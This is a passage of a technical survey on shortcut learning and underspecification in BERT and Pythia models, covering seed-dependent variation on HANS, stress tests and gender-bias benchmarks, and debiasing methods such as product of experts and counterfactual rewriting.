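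Bhaskar and colleagues found that the same nine attention heads appeared in all the pruned versions, including those that failed completely. This contradicts the idea that BERT contains separate, competing circuits, one for the shortcut and one for syntax, and that training eventually settles on one of them. Four of the nine heads connect words that occur in both sentences. All nine were in place before HANS accuracy began to rise during fine-tuning. As it rose, the number of components needed to reproduce the model's behaviour on HANS increased sharply, while the number needed for MNLI stayed about the same.

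BERT seems to learn a detector for repeated words first and then add heads that correct it to varying degrees. Switching off the shared heads made accuracy on HANS much worse, so the correction depends on the detector. This would fit the scatter among the 100 runs if they all learn the detector but differ in how much correction they add. Bhaskar and colleagues looked inside individual models and did not compare those runs, so this explanation remains untested.

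## Five pretrainings of BERT: gender stereotypes and inference stress tests

The 100 models in McCoy and colleagues' experiment all started from the same pretrained network, so the experiment couldn't test whether the pretraining seed also affects which shortcuts a model learns. Testing that requires several pretrainings. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT-large (340 million weights) five times on the same Wikipedia and book text, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each of the five checkpoints (saved sets of weights) 20 times per task, again with different seeds, which produced 100 models per task in five families of 20. If models from the same family behave more alike than models from different families, pretraining has left a difference that fine-tuning didn't remove.

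### A gender shortcut in sentence similarity

One task was to score how similar two sentences are in meaning. On the ordinary test, the models' scores correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90.

The stress test used templates that Webster and colleagues had published in 2020. For each profession there are three sentences, such as "a doctor is walking", "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking". The *similarity delta* for "doctor" is

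$$\Delta_{\text{doctor}} = \text{sim}(\text{woman}, \text{doctor}) - \text{sim}(\text{man}, \text{doctor}),$$

where each word stands for its sentence. The sentence about the doctor gives no information about gender, so the delta should be about zero. A negative delta means that the model treats doctors as more like men than like women.

D'Amour and colleagues then calculated how closely each model's deltas follow the percentage of women in each profession, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The following example uses invented numbers for two models.

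| Profession | Share of women | Delta, model A | Delta, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| mechanic | 10% | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| doctor | 40% | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| nurse | 85% | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| **Correlation with share of women** | | **0.98** | **0.11** |

Model A's deltas follow the gender makeup of occupations almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.98. Model B also has nonzero deltas where they should be zero, but they have little to do with that makeup. The correlation doesn't depend on the size of the deltas, so model A's would still be 0.98 if all its deltas were a tenth as large.

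The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 real models, so versions of the same procedure produced models that differed considerably in how closely they followed employment statistics.

The other task was pronoun resolution, or deciding which noun a pronoun refers to. In a sentence like "The mechanic told the customer that she had finished the repair", the meaning shows that "she" is the mechanic. The delta here is the change in the probability the model assigns to the profession when the pronoun's gender changes. Ordinary accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5% in all 100 models, but the delta's correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found correlations of 0.31 to 0.55 for different types of pronoun-resolution systems, so changing the seed made about as much difference as changing the type of system.

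### Does accuracy require the stereotype?

Stereotyping could in principle be a structural failure. If the doctors in the training texts are mostly men, a model might have to use that fact to get the best score. The most accurate models should then also be the most stereotyped.

D'Amour and colleagues ranked the models by accuracy and by gender correlation, then compared the two rankings using the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronoun resolution, and both 95% confidence intervals reached zero. Accuracy rank therefore accounts for only about 4% (0.21 squared) of the variation in stereotype rank on the first task, and less than 1% on the second. Choosing the most accurate model gives a developer almost no control over stereotyping, but a developer can choose the least stereotyped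 model with little or no loss of accuracy.

These rank correlations may be somewhat too low. The models' accuracies are so close together that their order is partly luck, and random order pulls any correlation towards zero. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the rankings alone. Pronoun models with gender correlations of 0.26 and 0.51 had accuracies within half a percentage point of each other, so the second model's extra stereotyping can't have been necessary for a good score.

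However, none of the 100 models had a correlation near zero on either task. The experiment shows that the *amount* of stereotyping is underspecified, but not that the same training procedure could produce an equally accurate model with no stereotyping. The stereotyping that all the models share may come from the training text or from a common inductive bias.

D'Amour and colleagues also used principal component analysis to find the main way in which 20 fine-tunings of a single checkpoint differed from one another. The leading pattern accounted for 22% of the variation in similarity scores, and its extreme cases involved gender stereotypes, although the analysis was not set up to look for gender. Models at one end gave low similarity to pairs such as a man and a nurse, or a woman and a carpenter, as if the two descriptions contradicted each other, while models at the other end did not.

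### Separating the effects of the two seeds

To measure how much the pretraining seed matters, D'Amour and colleagues used the *F statistic*, the ratio of the variance between pretrainings to the variance within them. (Their table captions give the ratio the other way round, but the main text and the values fit this version.) With $K = 5$ checkpoints and $n = 20$ fine-tunings of each, the standard formula is

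$$F = \frac{\frac{n}{K-1}\sum_{k}(\bar y_k - \bar y)^2}{\frac{1}{K(n-1)}\sum_{k}\sum_{j}(y_{kj} - \bar y_k)^2}.$$

Here $y_{kj}$ is the result of fine-tuning run $j$ from checkpoint $k$, $\bar y_k$ is the average for that checkpoint, and $\bar y$ is the overall average. If the pretraining seed made no difference, $F$ would be close to 1.

For the gender correlation, $F$ was 9.66 on sentence similarity and 7.91 on pronoun resolution. These values are easier to interpret as shares of the total variance, approximately $(F-1)/(F-1+n)$. By this formula, the pretraining seed accounts for about 30% of the variance in stereotyping on sentence similarity and 26% on pronoun resolution, and the rest arises during fine-tuning. These shares are very rough because there are only five checkpoints, and D'Amour and colleagues warn against treating the $F$ values as formal significance tests.

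The pretraining seed also affected accuracy, especially on pronoun resolution, where $F$ was 48.98. Accuracy was almost unrelated to stereotyping across checkpoints.

### StereoSet and the problem of small categories

Stereotypes can also differ between checkpoints before any fine-tuning. StereoSet, a benchmark by Nadeem and colleagues (2020), contains passages with a missing word or sentence and three ways to fill the gap. One option fits a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion, another goes against it, and the third makes no sense. The benchmark scores how often a model rejects the nonsense and how often it prefers the stereotype, then combines the two into an overall score.

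The five BERT checkpoints differed by up to 3.35 points on the overall score. This was more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard in October 2020, although those models differed in size, design and training data. The checkpoints varied more in their preference for stereotypes than in their ability to reject nonsense, which is close to what pretraining teaches. They also varied more on single categories, such as religion, than overall.

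Small categories produce noisier scores, so more variation within categories isn't necessarily evidence of different prejudices. This problem can be serious. A newer paper, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tested ten pretrainings of Pythia-410M, a text-generating model slightly larger than BERT-large. Overall scores were fairly stable, with a range of 2.94 points on StereoSet and 3.94 on CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark that compares stereotyped sentences with altered versions. But the range was 19.44 points on the CrowS-Pairs items about physical appearance.

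Yahia and colleagues conclude that overall scores can hide large differences within categories. But the reported percentages imply that the physical-appearance category has only 72 items. If every model had a 57% chance of choosing the stereotype on each item, which was the average rate, the standard deviation between models would be 5.8 points, close to the observed 5.9. The range of 19 points therefore gives little reason to think that some seeds are consistently more prejudiced about appearance than others.

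Picking a seed that does well on one benchmark is a poor way to get a less biased model. In their results, the seed with the most balanced score on CrowS-Pairs was not the most balanced on StereoSet, and the ranking of seeds kept changing during pretraining.

Averaging over seeds is more useful than relying on a single one. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* reports that a given cognitive bias was almost absent with some fine-tuning seeds and strong with others. The average over three seeds, however, correlated strongly with the results for the original fully fine-tuned models.

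### How Naik and colleagues built their stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned the five checkpoints on MNLI and tested them on HANS and on a set of stress tests that predate BERT. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) designed those stress tests in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* after sorting samples of errors by the best sentence-encoding model of the time according to their probable cause. In the sample from the training genres, misleading word overlap accounted for 29% of the errors and negation for 13%. They then wrote programs to generate many examples of six kinds of difficulty. The table gives the accuracy of the model they had studied, which scored 74.2% on ordinary MNLI pairs.

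| Test | How the program makes a pair | Correct label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | Replaces a word with its opposite: "I love the Cinderella story" → "I hate the Cinderella story" | contradiction | 15.1% |
| Numerical reasoning | Changes or qualifies a number: "350 pounds of cement" → "less than 750 pounds of cement" | any of the three | 21.2% |
| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | unchanged | 47.2% |
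| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | unchanged | 39.5% |
| Length mismatch | Adds "and true is true" to the premise five times | unchanged | 48.2% |
| Spelling errors | Misspells a word in the hypothesis: "the" → "teh" | unchanged | 51.1% |

The added phrases don't change the label because they are true in every situation. A premise that entails a hypothesis also entails that hypothesis combined with something that is always true, and the same reasoning works for contradiction and neutral pairs. Naik and colleagues checked whether the odd phrasing confused people, and found that human labels agreed with the intended ones on 91% of the word-overlap pairs and 85% of the length-mismatch pairs. The antonym test is less reliable, since at least two of three annotators confirmed a contradiction in only 86% of a sample.

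The name of a test doesn't always identify the shortcut behind a failure. When Naik and colleagues added the phrase "and false is not true" in their negation test, models answered "neutral" more often but not "contradiction", even though "not" is a cue for contradiction in MNLI. The added words probably had this effect because they reduced the overlap between hypothesis and premise, so for these models the negation test was largely another test of word overlap.

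### Inference results for the five checkpoints

All 100 fine-tuned models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI's training genres and between 83.8% and 84.7% on its new genres. Their scores varied much more on most stress tests. The table shows how strongly each result depended on the pretraining seed, and how well a model's rank on MNLI predicted its rank on the stress test. "New genres" refers to versions of the stress tests built from MNLI's second test set.

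| Stress test | F | Rank correlation with MNLI accuracy | Same, new genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 15.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Numerical reasoning | 12.0 | 0.18 | – |
| Word overlap | 10.0 | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| Negation | 19.6 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Length mismatch | 4.8 | 0.33 | −0.03 |
| Spelling errors | 25.1 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| HANS | 5.0 | 0.07 | – |

Every $F$ value is well above 1, so the pretraining seed had some lasting effect on all the tests. A high $F$ means only that the differences between families were large compared with the differences inside them, so the effect itself can still be small. On ordinary MNLI pairs from new genres, $F$ was 20.2 even though all the models were within a point of one another. On HANS, the pretraining seed accounts for only about 16% of the variance by the formula above, which fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning a single checkpoint can produce very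 different HANS scores.

MNLI accuracy poorly predicted performance on most of the stress tests. Spelling errors were the clear exception, with correlations of about 0.4 on both versions. This is probably because a pair with one misspelled word is still very similar to an ordinary MNLI pair, so the same abilities help with both. Length mismatch also had a moderate correlation of 0.33, which disappeared in the new genres.

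The stress tests were only weakly related to one another, too. HANS never correlated with another test at more than about 0.2, even the one called "word overlap". Those two tests do differ, since most of the difficulty in HANS comes from hypotheses made entirely of the premise's words, whereas Naik and colleagues' test adds words that the premise doesn't contain. The strongest correlations, about 0.8 for antonyms and for spelling, were between two versions of the same test.

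There is therefore no sign of a seed that avoids all the shortcuts. A model that passes one test may still fail another, so a developer would have to test for each important behaviour separately. D'Amour and colleagues add that a stress-test result describes a single checkpoint, and that conclusions about BERT as a design require results from several.

### MultiBERTs: 25 pretrainings for other researchers

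Most researchers can't pretrain BERT repeatedly, so Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 checkpoints of BERT-base with their paper *The MultiBERTs*. The checkpoints differ only in their initial weights and the order of their training data. Each took about four and a half days to train on 16 of Google's specialised processors. The release also includes 140 intermediate checkpoints from five of the training runs.

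The original BERT is fairly typical of this collection on most tasks, but it beat all 25 new checkpoints on the Quora paraphrase task and did worse than them on question answering. Small changes in the training recipe may partly explain these differences, because Sellam and colleagues could not reproduce the original results exactly.

The collection confirms that differences from pretraining matter more outside the benchmark. The table shows how often two fine-tuned models gave the same answer.

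| Test pairs | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS, non-entailed | 88.3% | 81.9% |

Changing the pretraining seed reduced agreement by 3.5 points on MNLI and by 6.4 points on the non-entailed HANS pairs. Accuracy on those pairs varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

### The Multi-Bootstrap

Having 25 checkpoints raises a statistical problem. An average score is uncertain because other seeds would have given different models, and because another test set would have contained different examples. Ordinary error bars usually cover only one of these. Sellam and colleagues' *Multi-Bootstrap* covers both by repeatedly simulating a new experiment from the existing results:

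1. Draw 25 checkpoints at random from the 25 available. A checkpoint can come up more than once, so some will be missing.
2. Draw a new test set from the existing examples in the same way.
3. Calculate the average score of the drawn checkpoints on the drawn examples. If there are several fine-tunings per checkpoint, average over them first.
4. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000. The spread of the results estimates the uncertainty of the original average.

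Suppose there are $C$ checkpoints and $N$ test examples, and checkpoint $c$ has the score $m_{ci}$ on example $i$. Each repetition calculates

$$\hat\theta^* = \frac{1}{CN}\sum_{c}\sum_{i} a_c\, b_i\, m_{ci},$$

where $a_c$ is the number of times that checkpoint $c$ came up in the draw, and $b_i$ is the number of times that example $i$ did. All the drawn models face the same drawn examples, just as they would in a real experiment.

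The method can also test whether a change to the training procedure helps. If the researcher applies the change to existing checkpoints, each checkpoint has a version before the change and one after it, and both use the same random draws. This pairing removes much of the noise, because a checkpoint with an unusually high score before the change often has one afterwards. If the changed models come from new pretrainings, they can't be paired this way, so the method draws the two groups of seeds separately.

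Sellam and colleagues found that gender bias in pronoun resolution varies with the pretraining seed. They trained a small classifier on top of each frozen checkpoint and measured how strongly its gender bias correlated with US employment statistics across 60 occupations. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across seeds. Differences between checkpoints accounted for most of this variation, a larger share than in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, probably because fine-tuning had much less to change when the checkpoints were frozen.

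They then tried to reduce the bias by continuing pretraining on text in which a program had randomly swapped "he" and "she". This should weaken the link between pronouns and occupations.

| Models | Accuracy | Correlation with employment statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Original 25 checkpoints | 62.6% | 0.423 |
| After extra training on swapped text | 62.3% | 0.261 |

The average reduction was 0.162 (p = 0.001), but a study comparing one model from each group could easily have missed it. After the extra training, correlations ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, so an original checkpoint at 0.1 would have looked less biased than a treated one at 0.4.

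The next comparison shows why both sources of uncertainty matter. Sellam and colleagues pretrained 25 more models on the swapped text from scratch, and the correlation fell further, from 0.256 to 0.192. Counting only the uncertainty from seeds gives a p-value of 0.005, which most researchers would call significant. Counting only the uncertainty from test examples gives 0.053, and counting both gives 0.132, so the further drop may have been due to chance.

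### Do generative models converge?

BERT predicts missing words, while most current language models generate text by predicting the next word. Next-word models seem much more stable in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which released 45 new pretrainings of the Pythia models. With the existing runs, this made ten seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy on standard tasks was similar across seeds, and the models learned linguistic information at about the same points in training.

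Only two runs, both at the largest size, were clear exceptions. Their training loss suddenly jumped and their final accuracy suffered. They also have the lowest CrowS-Pairs scores in Yahia and colleagues' experiment. Without them, the range of overall scores falls from 3.94 to about 2.0 points. About half of the apparent variation in stereotyping therefore depends on two runs that went wrong, and a difference between a good model and a damaged one isn't underspecification. Van der Wal and colleagues found large variation in gender bias scores and attribute it to unreliable benchmarks.

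But models with similar accuracy often gave different answers. They measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It settled at about 0.5. On a question with four options and 25% agreement by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means two models choose the same answer only about 62% of the time. Small models often guess, which explains some of the disagreement, but a stable average score doesn't show that the models are interchangeable.

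Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the models' predictions more directly. Given the same text, each model assigns a probability to every possible next token. They measured the difference between two models' probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities are identical, and defined convergence as

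$$\text{conv} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta'})\big].$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are two models from different seeds, and higher values mean more similar predictions. Using five seeds of each Pythia size, they found four phases:

- Up to about step 16, all the models give nearly equal probability to every token.
- Until step 256, they quickly become more alike as they learn how common each token is.
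- Until about step 2,000, they become less alike as they begin to use context.
- After that, the larger models slowly become more alike again, while the smallest ones hardly do.

During the third phase, the models' predictions of real text kept improving even as they diverged from one another. By the end, the predictions were similar for frequent words and for function words such as "the", but much less similar for rare words and for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Fehlauer and colleagues found the later phases in the MultiBERTs too, so the pattern isn't limited to generative models.

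The evidence doesn't show that larger models leave less room for shortcuts to vary, because convergence on ordinary text is compatible with underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues' models also agreed closely on ordinary MNLI accuracy but differed on stress tests. BERT-large is already close in size to the largest model in these experiments.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) provides a little evidence from a larger model, which has 3 billion weights and was pretrained with three different seeds. The average score on general tasks varied by only 0.5 points, while the score on BLiMP, which tests whether models prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, varied by 1.6 points. Scores on the more specific test again varied more, but three seeds are few and both differences are small.

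The clearest recent evidence that pretraining seeds can matter comes from much smaller models. Yang and Park, whose geometry task about cities showed when fine-tuning seeds matter, pretrained 278 Transformers that differed only in their seeds. The models' final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, but after fine-tuning, accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities ranged from 7% to 50%. Low pretraining loss did little to identify the good models, since only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 best.

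They traced the difference to how each model represented the cities internally. When they trained two poor models to imitate a good model's internal representations before and during fine-tuning, accuracy rose to 28% and 27%. Training them to imitate the good model's outputs produced no such improvement, even though their predictions became more like the good model's. A similar transfer of representations between pretrainings of Pythia with 160 million weights raised accuracy on an unfamiliar two-step reasoning test from 25.6% to 40.3%, compared with a control in which the model imitated itself.

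## Attempts to train the shortcut away

Researchers typically test a method for removing shortcuts by training BERT on MNLI and evaluating it on HANS. Adding HANS-like pairs to the training set works very well, but someone must first identify the weakness and write examples of it. Most of the methods below are meant to require less of this manual work.

A method that removes shortcuts has to add something to the specification. When a real feature and a cue always agree in the training data, as in the earlier linear example, the data doesn't show which is which. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves that on an input where the two disagree, any answer that is right under one reading of the task is wrong under the other.

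MNLI is slightly less ambiguous than this, because it contains a few hundred pairs in which the premise has all the words of the hypothesis but doesn't entail it. Attempts to train the shortcut away can therefore either bring in outside knowledge about the cue or give these exceptions more influence during training.

### Product of experts

*Product of experts* uses outside knowledge. It starts with a deliberately limited *bias-only model*, which receives only the suspected cue, such as the amount of word overlap. The main model then trains in combination with it. If the bias-only model gives label $k$ the probability $b_k$ and the main model gives it $p_k$, the combined prediction is

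$$q_k = \frac{b_k\,p_k}{\sum_j b_j\,p_j},$$

and the loss is $-\log q_y$, where $y$ is the correct label. Only the main model's weights change. After training, the researcher discards the bias-only model and uses the main model alone.

To see the effect, let $z_k$ be the main model's score for label $k$ before the scores become probabilities. The derivative of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log q_y)}{\partial z_k} = q_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y],$$

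where the last term is 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise. Each example therefore pushes the correct label's score up with a force of $1-q_y$. In ordinary training the force is $1-p_y$. If the bias-only model already solves an example, $q_y$ is close to 1 and the example has almost no influence.

By McCoy and colleagues' counts for MNLI, 2,158 of the pairs with full overlap are entailed and 261 are not, so a well-calibrated bias-only model gives entailment a probability of 0.89. Suppose there are only two labels and the main model still gives each a probability of 0.5.

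| Pairs with full overlap | Number | Force per pair, ordinary | Force per pair, product of experts | Total, ordinary | Total, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed | 2,158 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 1,079 | 233 |
| Not entailed | 261 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 131 | 233 |

In ordinary training, the pairs that fit the overlap cue outweigh the exceptions by eight to one. With product of experts, the two totals cancel exactly, so training no longer pushes the main model to treat overlap as a sign of entailment.

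Product of experts trains the main model to do without word overlap, which is useful evidence on MNLI when a sentence pair is hard to judge. In three separate comparisons, the method lowered BERT's MNLI accuracy by about one point.

The result depends heavily on what information the bias-only model is given about the shortcut. When Alavi gave it hand-made features that describe the HANS heuristics, BERT's HANS accuracy rose from 59.0% to 69.8%, and accuracy on the worst of the six HANS categories rose from 5.8% to 38.7%. When the bias-only model was a weak learner with no information about the shortcut, HANS accuracy reached only 59.8%. The loss function was the same in both cases, so about ten points of the 11-point gain came from describing the shortcut in advance.

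### Finding the cues automatically

Ravuru and Srivastava designed UNMASK to supply that knowledge without a human expert. As described earlier, the program finds surface patterns and tests them with rewritten pairs. Before the rewriting, it runs a check that takes less work, using pairs that contain a pattern but for which the pattern's usual label is wrong. If the classifier gives these pairs that label more often than it does pairs without the pattern, the pattern goes on to the full test.

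The rewriting test measures how far the probability of the associated label falls when the pattern disappears.

| Pattern | Associated label | Average change in probability | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | −15.0 points | yes | yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | −7.9 points | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | −11.1 points | yes | yes |
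| "There", "is" or similar in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | −6.8 points | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | −7.4 points | no | no |

The test confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The "no" verdicts are much less reliable than the "yes" verdicts. The pattern in the last row changed the probability about as much as some that passed, but it failed because only 27 rewritten pairs were available, which gave the test about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

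Some rewrites also keep the negation but word it differently. In one pair, the original hypothesis was that "no one knows" how to build in the pagoda style, and the rewrite was that temples "cannot" use the style because it is "unknown". The program counted the negation as removed because "cannot" was not on its list of negative words. If BERT responds to "cannot" much as it does to "no", such errors make its reliance on negation look smaller than it is.

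The researchers then gave the confirmed patterns to several debiasing methods and trained each with three seeds. Product of experts used a bias-only model that received a yes or no for each pattern. The table gives the average accuracy and the standard deviation across seeds.

| BERT-base | Plain | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.6% ± 0.2 | 83.7% ± 0.3 |
| HANS overall | 52.4% ± 1.7 | 63.8% ± 4.1 |
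| Not entailed: lexical overlap | 9.5% ± 9.8 | 54.3% ± 18.9 |
| Not entailed: subsequence | 1.4% ± 1.2 | 15.3% ± 2.7 |
| Not entailed: constituent | 5.3% ± 0.9 | 29.0% ± 1.9 |

The average gain is large, but the three product-of-experts runs scored 51%, 75% and 37% on the lexical-overlap cases. A variant that also weighted the groups to balance them reached 65.0% overall, with a similar spread. Part of the gain came from the models answering "entailment" less often. Ravuru and Srivastava say accuracy on entailed pairs was above 97% for nearly every method, but the figures above imply that product of experts lowered it from about 99% to 95%.

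For comparison, they built bias-only models from simpler lists, such as the ten single words most strongly associated with a label. On one seed, these reached about 40% on the lexical-overlap cases. That is worse than two of the three UNMASK runs and better than the third, so a different seed could reverse the ranking.

Less dependence on the confirmed patterns also does not guarantee a better HANS score. Another method in the comparison retrains only the last layer of the trained network, on data in which each pattern appears equally often with every label. This reduced the effect of removing the patterns by 62%, compared with 52% for product of experts. But it did not meaningfully improve the HANS score, and it lowered the MNLI score by 3.4 points.

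### Learning from the first model's mistakes

*Just Train Twice* needs no description of the cue. It trains an ordinary model, collects the training examples the model gets wrong, and trains a second model in which those examples count several times. The method assumes that a model that relies on a shortcut will fail mostly on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Suppose the first model gets all 261 non-entailed overlap pairs wrong and all 2,158 entailed ones right. If each mistake counts six times, as in Alavi's experiment, the 261 exceptions count as 1,566, and the weighted share of overlap pairs that support the shortcut falls from 89% to 58%. But the weight also rises for other examples the first model gets wrong, including mislabelled and very hard ones.

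In that experiment, the method raised accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS from 20.0% to 33.8%, but overall accuracy fell slightly, from 59.0% to 58.3%. This implies that accuracy on the entailed half dropped from 98% to about 83%. MNLI accuracy also fell by five points. The second model answered "entailment" less often but was not much better at identifying it.

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, use the same source of information differently. Their method, InterpoLL, first trains a very small model and treats the examples it gets wrong as exceptions. BERT then trains on all the examples, but with altered internal representations for the ones that the small model got right. If $f(x_i)$ is BERT's summary of such an example and $f(x_j)$ is its summary of a random exception *with the same label*, the classifier receives

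$$z_i = (1-\lambda)\,f(x_i) + \lambda\,f(x_j), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 0.5,$$

with a new random $\lambda$ each time. A typical non-entailed pair shares few words, and an exception shares many. Mixing the two makes high overlap more common among non-entailed examples, and the label stays correct because both examples have it.

Over five seeds, InterpoLL raised HANS accuracy from 62.4% to 75.6%, while MNLI accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.6%. In the same comparison, product of experts reached 69.7% on HANS and Just Train Twice reached 71.8%. About half of InterpoLL's gain may have little to do with exceptions to the shortcut, because an older method that mixes random pairs of examples and their labels reached 69.3%.

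Another of the paper's results is hard to believe. With 5% of the training labels deliberately wrong, plain BERT's MNLI accuracy reportedly fell from 84.9% to 41.8%, far more than so little noise should cause. InterpoLL's accuracy fell to 64.8%. The HANS result should therefore be replicated before anyone relies on its size.

Korakakis and colleagues also tested how easily a probe could detect the cues in each model's representations. On their scale, overlap scored 2.9 in plain BERT and 3.9 after either product of experts or Just Train Twice. These methods therefore seem to change how the model uses the cue without erasing it, and may even make it more prominent. InterpoLL scored 2.7, too close to plain BERT's score to count as a reduction.

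### Rewriting the training pairs

*Counterfactual rewriting* changes the suspected cue in a training example and keeps the correct label. If $x'$ is the rewritten version of $x$, a typical loss is

$$-\log p(y\,|\,x') + \mu\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\,|\,x')\big).$$

The first term of the loss rewards the correct answer on the rewritten example. The second penalises the model for giving different predictions on the original and rewritten examples, which adds the information that the change should not affect the answer.

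Rewriting usually covers only some of the cues, and removing one can make a model worse on particular inputs. Researchers call this the *Whac-a-Mole effect*. Alavi analyses it in a linear model with independent features that weights each feature's vote by its log-odds of agreeing with the label. Suppose the real feature agrees with the label 80% of the time and three cues agree 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. The real feature then has a weight of 1.39, and the cues have weights of 2.94, 1.99 and 0.41. The table shows the total score when the real feature points to the right answer and some of the cues point to the wrong one. A positive total means the model answers correctly.

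| Misleading cues | No cue removed | 95% cue removed | 95% and 88% cues removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 88% cue | +2.7 | −0.2 | +1.8 |
| All three | −4.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |

Removing the strongest cue turns a correct answer in the top row into an error, because that cue had outweighed the misleading one. Alavi proves that in this model the worst combination of cues cannot become harder as training covers more cues, though some individual groups do.

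To test this on text, Alavi had a language model rewrite 50,000 MNLI pairs under twelve instructions, such as increasing the overlap, adding a negation or making the hypothesis longer. A separate inference model rejected rewrites that seemed to change the label. In one baseline, an automated adversary chose the instruction that most changed BERT's predictions. Alavi then trained BERT on those rewrites and repeated the process with further adversaries. HANS accuracy fell from 59.0% to 56.6% after the first adversary, then rose to 62.3% with six.

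Alavi calls the initial drop a Whac-a-Mole step, but it may instead come from label errors, since the first adversary always chose to lengthen the hypothesis, the instruction with the highest estimated rate of such errors. The recovery may reflect longer training. A single adversary with the same 12,000 training steps also reached 62.3%, and Alavi's method, PEEL, scored 57.2% after 4,000 steps and 62.4% after 12,000. This fits Tu and colleagues' finding that HANS accuracy keeps rising long after MNLI accuracy has levelled off. Alavi's comparison has no plain BERT trained for the same extra steps, so even the remaining gains are uncertain.

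Using all twelve rewriting instructions equally reached 64.7%, slightly more than any method that selected among them. A version of PEEL that looks for shortcuts in the model's mistakes proposed differences in style and sentence complexity, but never word overlap. It relied on word statistics for single sentences and on a language model that read sample pairs and listed differences between them. Neither picked up the relation between premise and hypothesis. UNMASK did find overlap, because its patterns could compare the two sentences. At most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites were non-entailed pairs with full overlap, the kind that HANS tests.

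### Training several predictors to disagree

DivDis, a method Lee, Yao and Finn published in 2022, is designed to address underspecification. It gives one network several output layers, or heads, and trains all of them to fit the labelled data. It also uses unlabelled examples from the setting where people will use the model, and minimises the mutual information between the heads' predictions on them, so that one head's answer reveals as little as possible about another's. Researchers then use a small number of new labels to choose which head to keep.

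Suppose the unlabelled examples include "The doctors visited the lawyer" paired with "The lawyer visited the doctors". One head might predict "entailment" and another "not entailment", although both do well on MNLI. A single correct label shows which head is right about that pair. A person can therefore choose between the heads with very few labels, and doesn't have to guess the shortcut before training.

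The method can expose an ambiguity only if it appears in the unlabelled examples. If those examples all came from MNLI, two accurate heads could hardly differ in how they use word overlap. The heads may also differ in some other way, with each still relying on a shortcut.

### Moving from a known cue to a hidden one

In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) tested what models learn in place of the cue that a debiasing method removes. They built six datasets, each with a real feature and two cues. The debiasing method targets one cue, a particular word or number. It has no information about the other, which is usually words or numbers that match across the two inputs.

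They fine-tuned BERT with three methods: *reweighting*, which gives less weight to examples that can be solved using the known cue; *confidence regularisation*, which discourages confident answers on those examples; and *product of experts*. All three greatly reduced reliance on the known cue. The table shows how often predictions followed the *hidden* cue, where 0.5 means the model ignored it and 1 means the model always followed it. The last column gives plain BERT's accuracy on examples with neither cue.

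| Task | Plain | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation | Plain accuracy without cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 94.5% |
| Compare two sums | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 83.0% |
| Test divisibility of sums | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 49.9% |
| Tell synonyms from antonyms | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 67.6% |
| Evaluate "and" and "or" | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 100% |
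| Resolve pronouns by common sense | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 50.2% |

Reweighting and product of experts increased reliance on the hidden cue in all six tasks. Confidence regularisation increased it in three. None of the methods improved accuracy without cues by more than 2.5 points. The shift to the hidden cue was smallest on the simple number comparison, which BERT had largely learned, and almost complete on the two tasks where it was at chance. If a model can't learn the intended rule, removing one shortcut probably leaves another as the easiest way to reduce the loss. That can't be the whole explanation, because reliance also rose on the logic task, which BERT had mastered.

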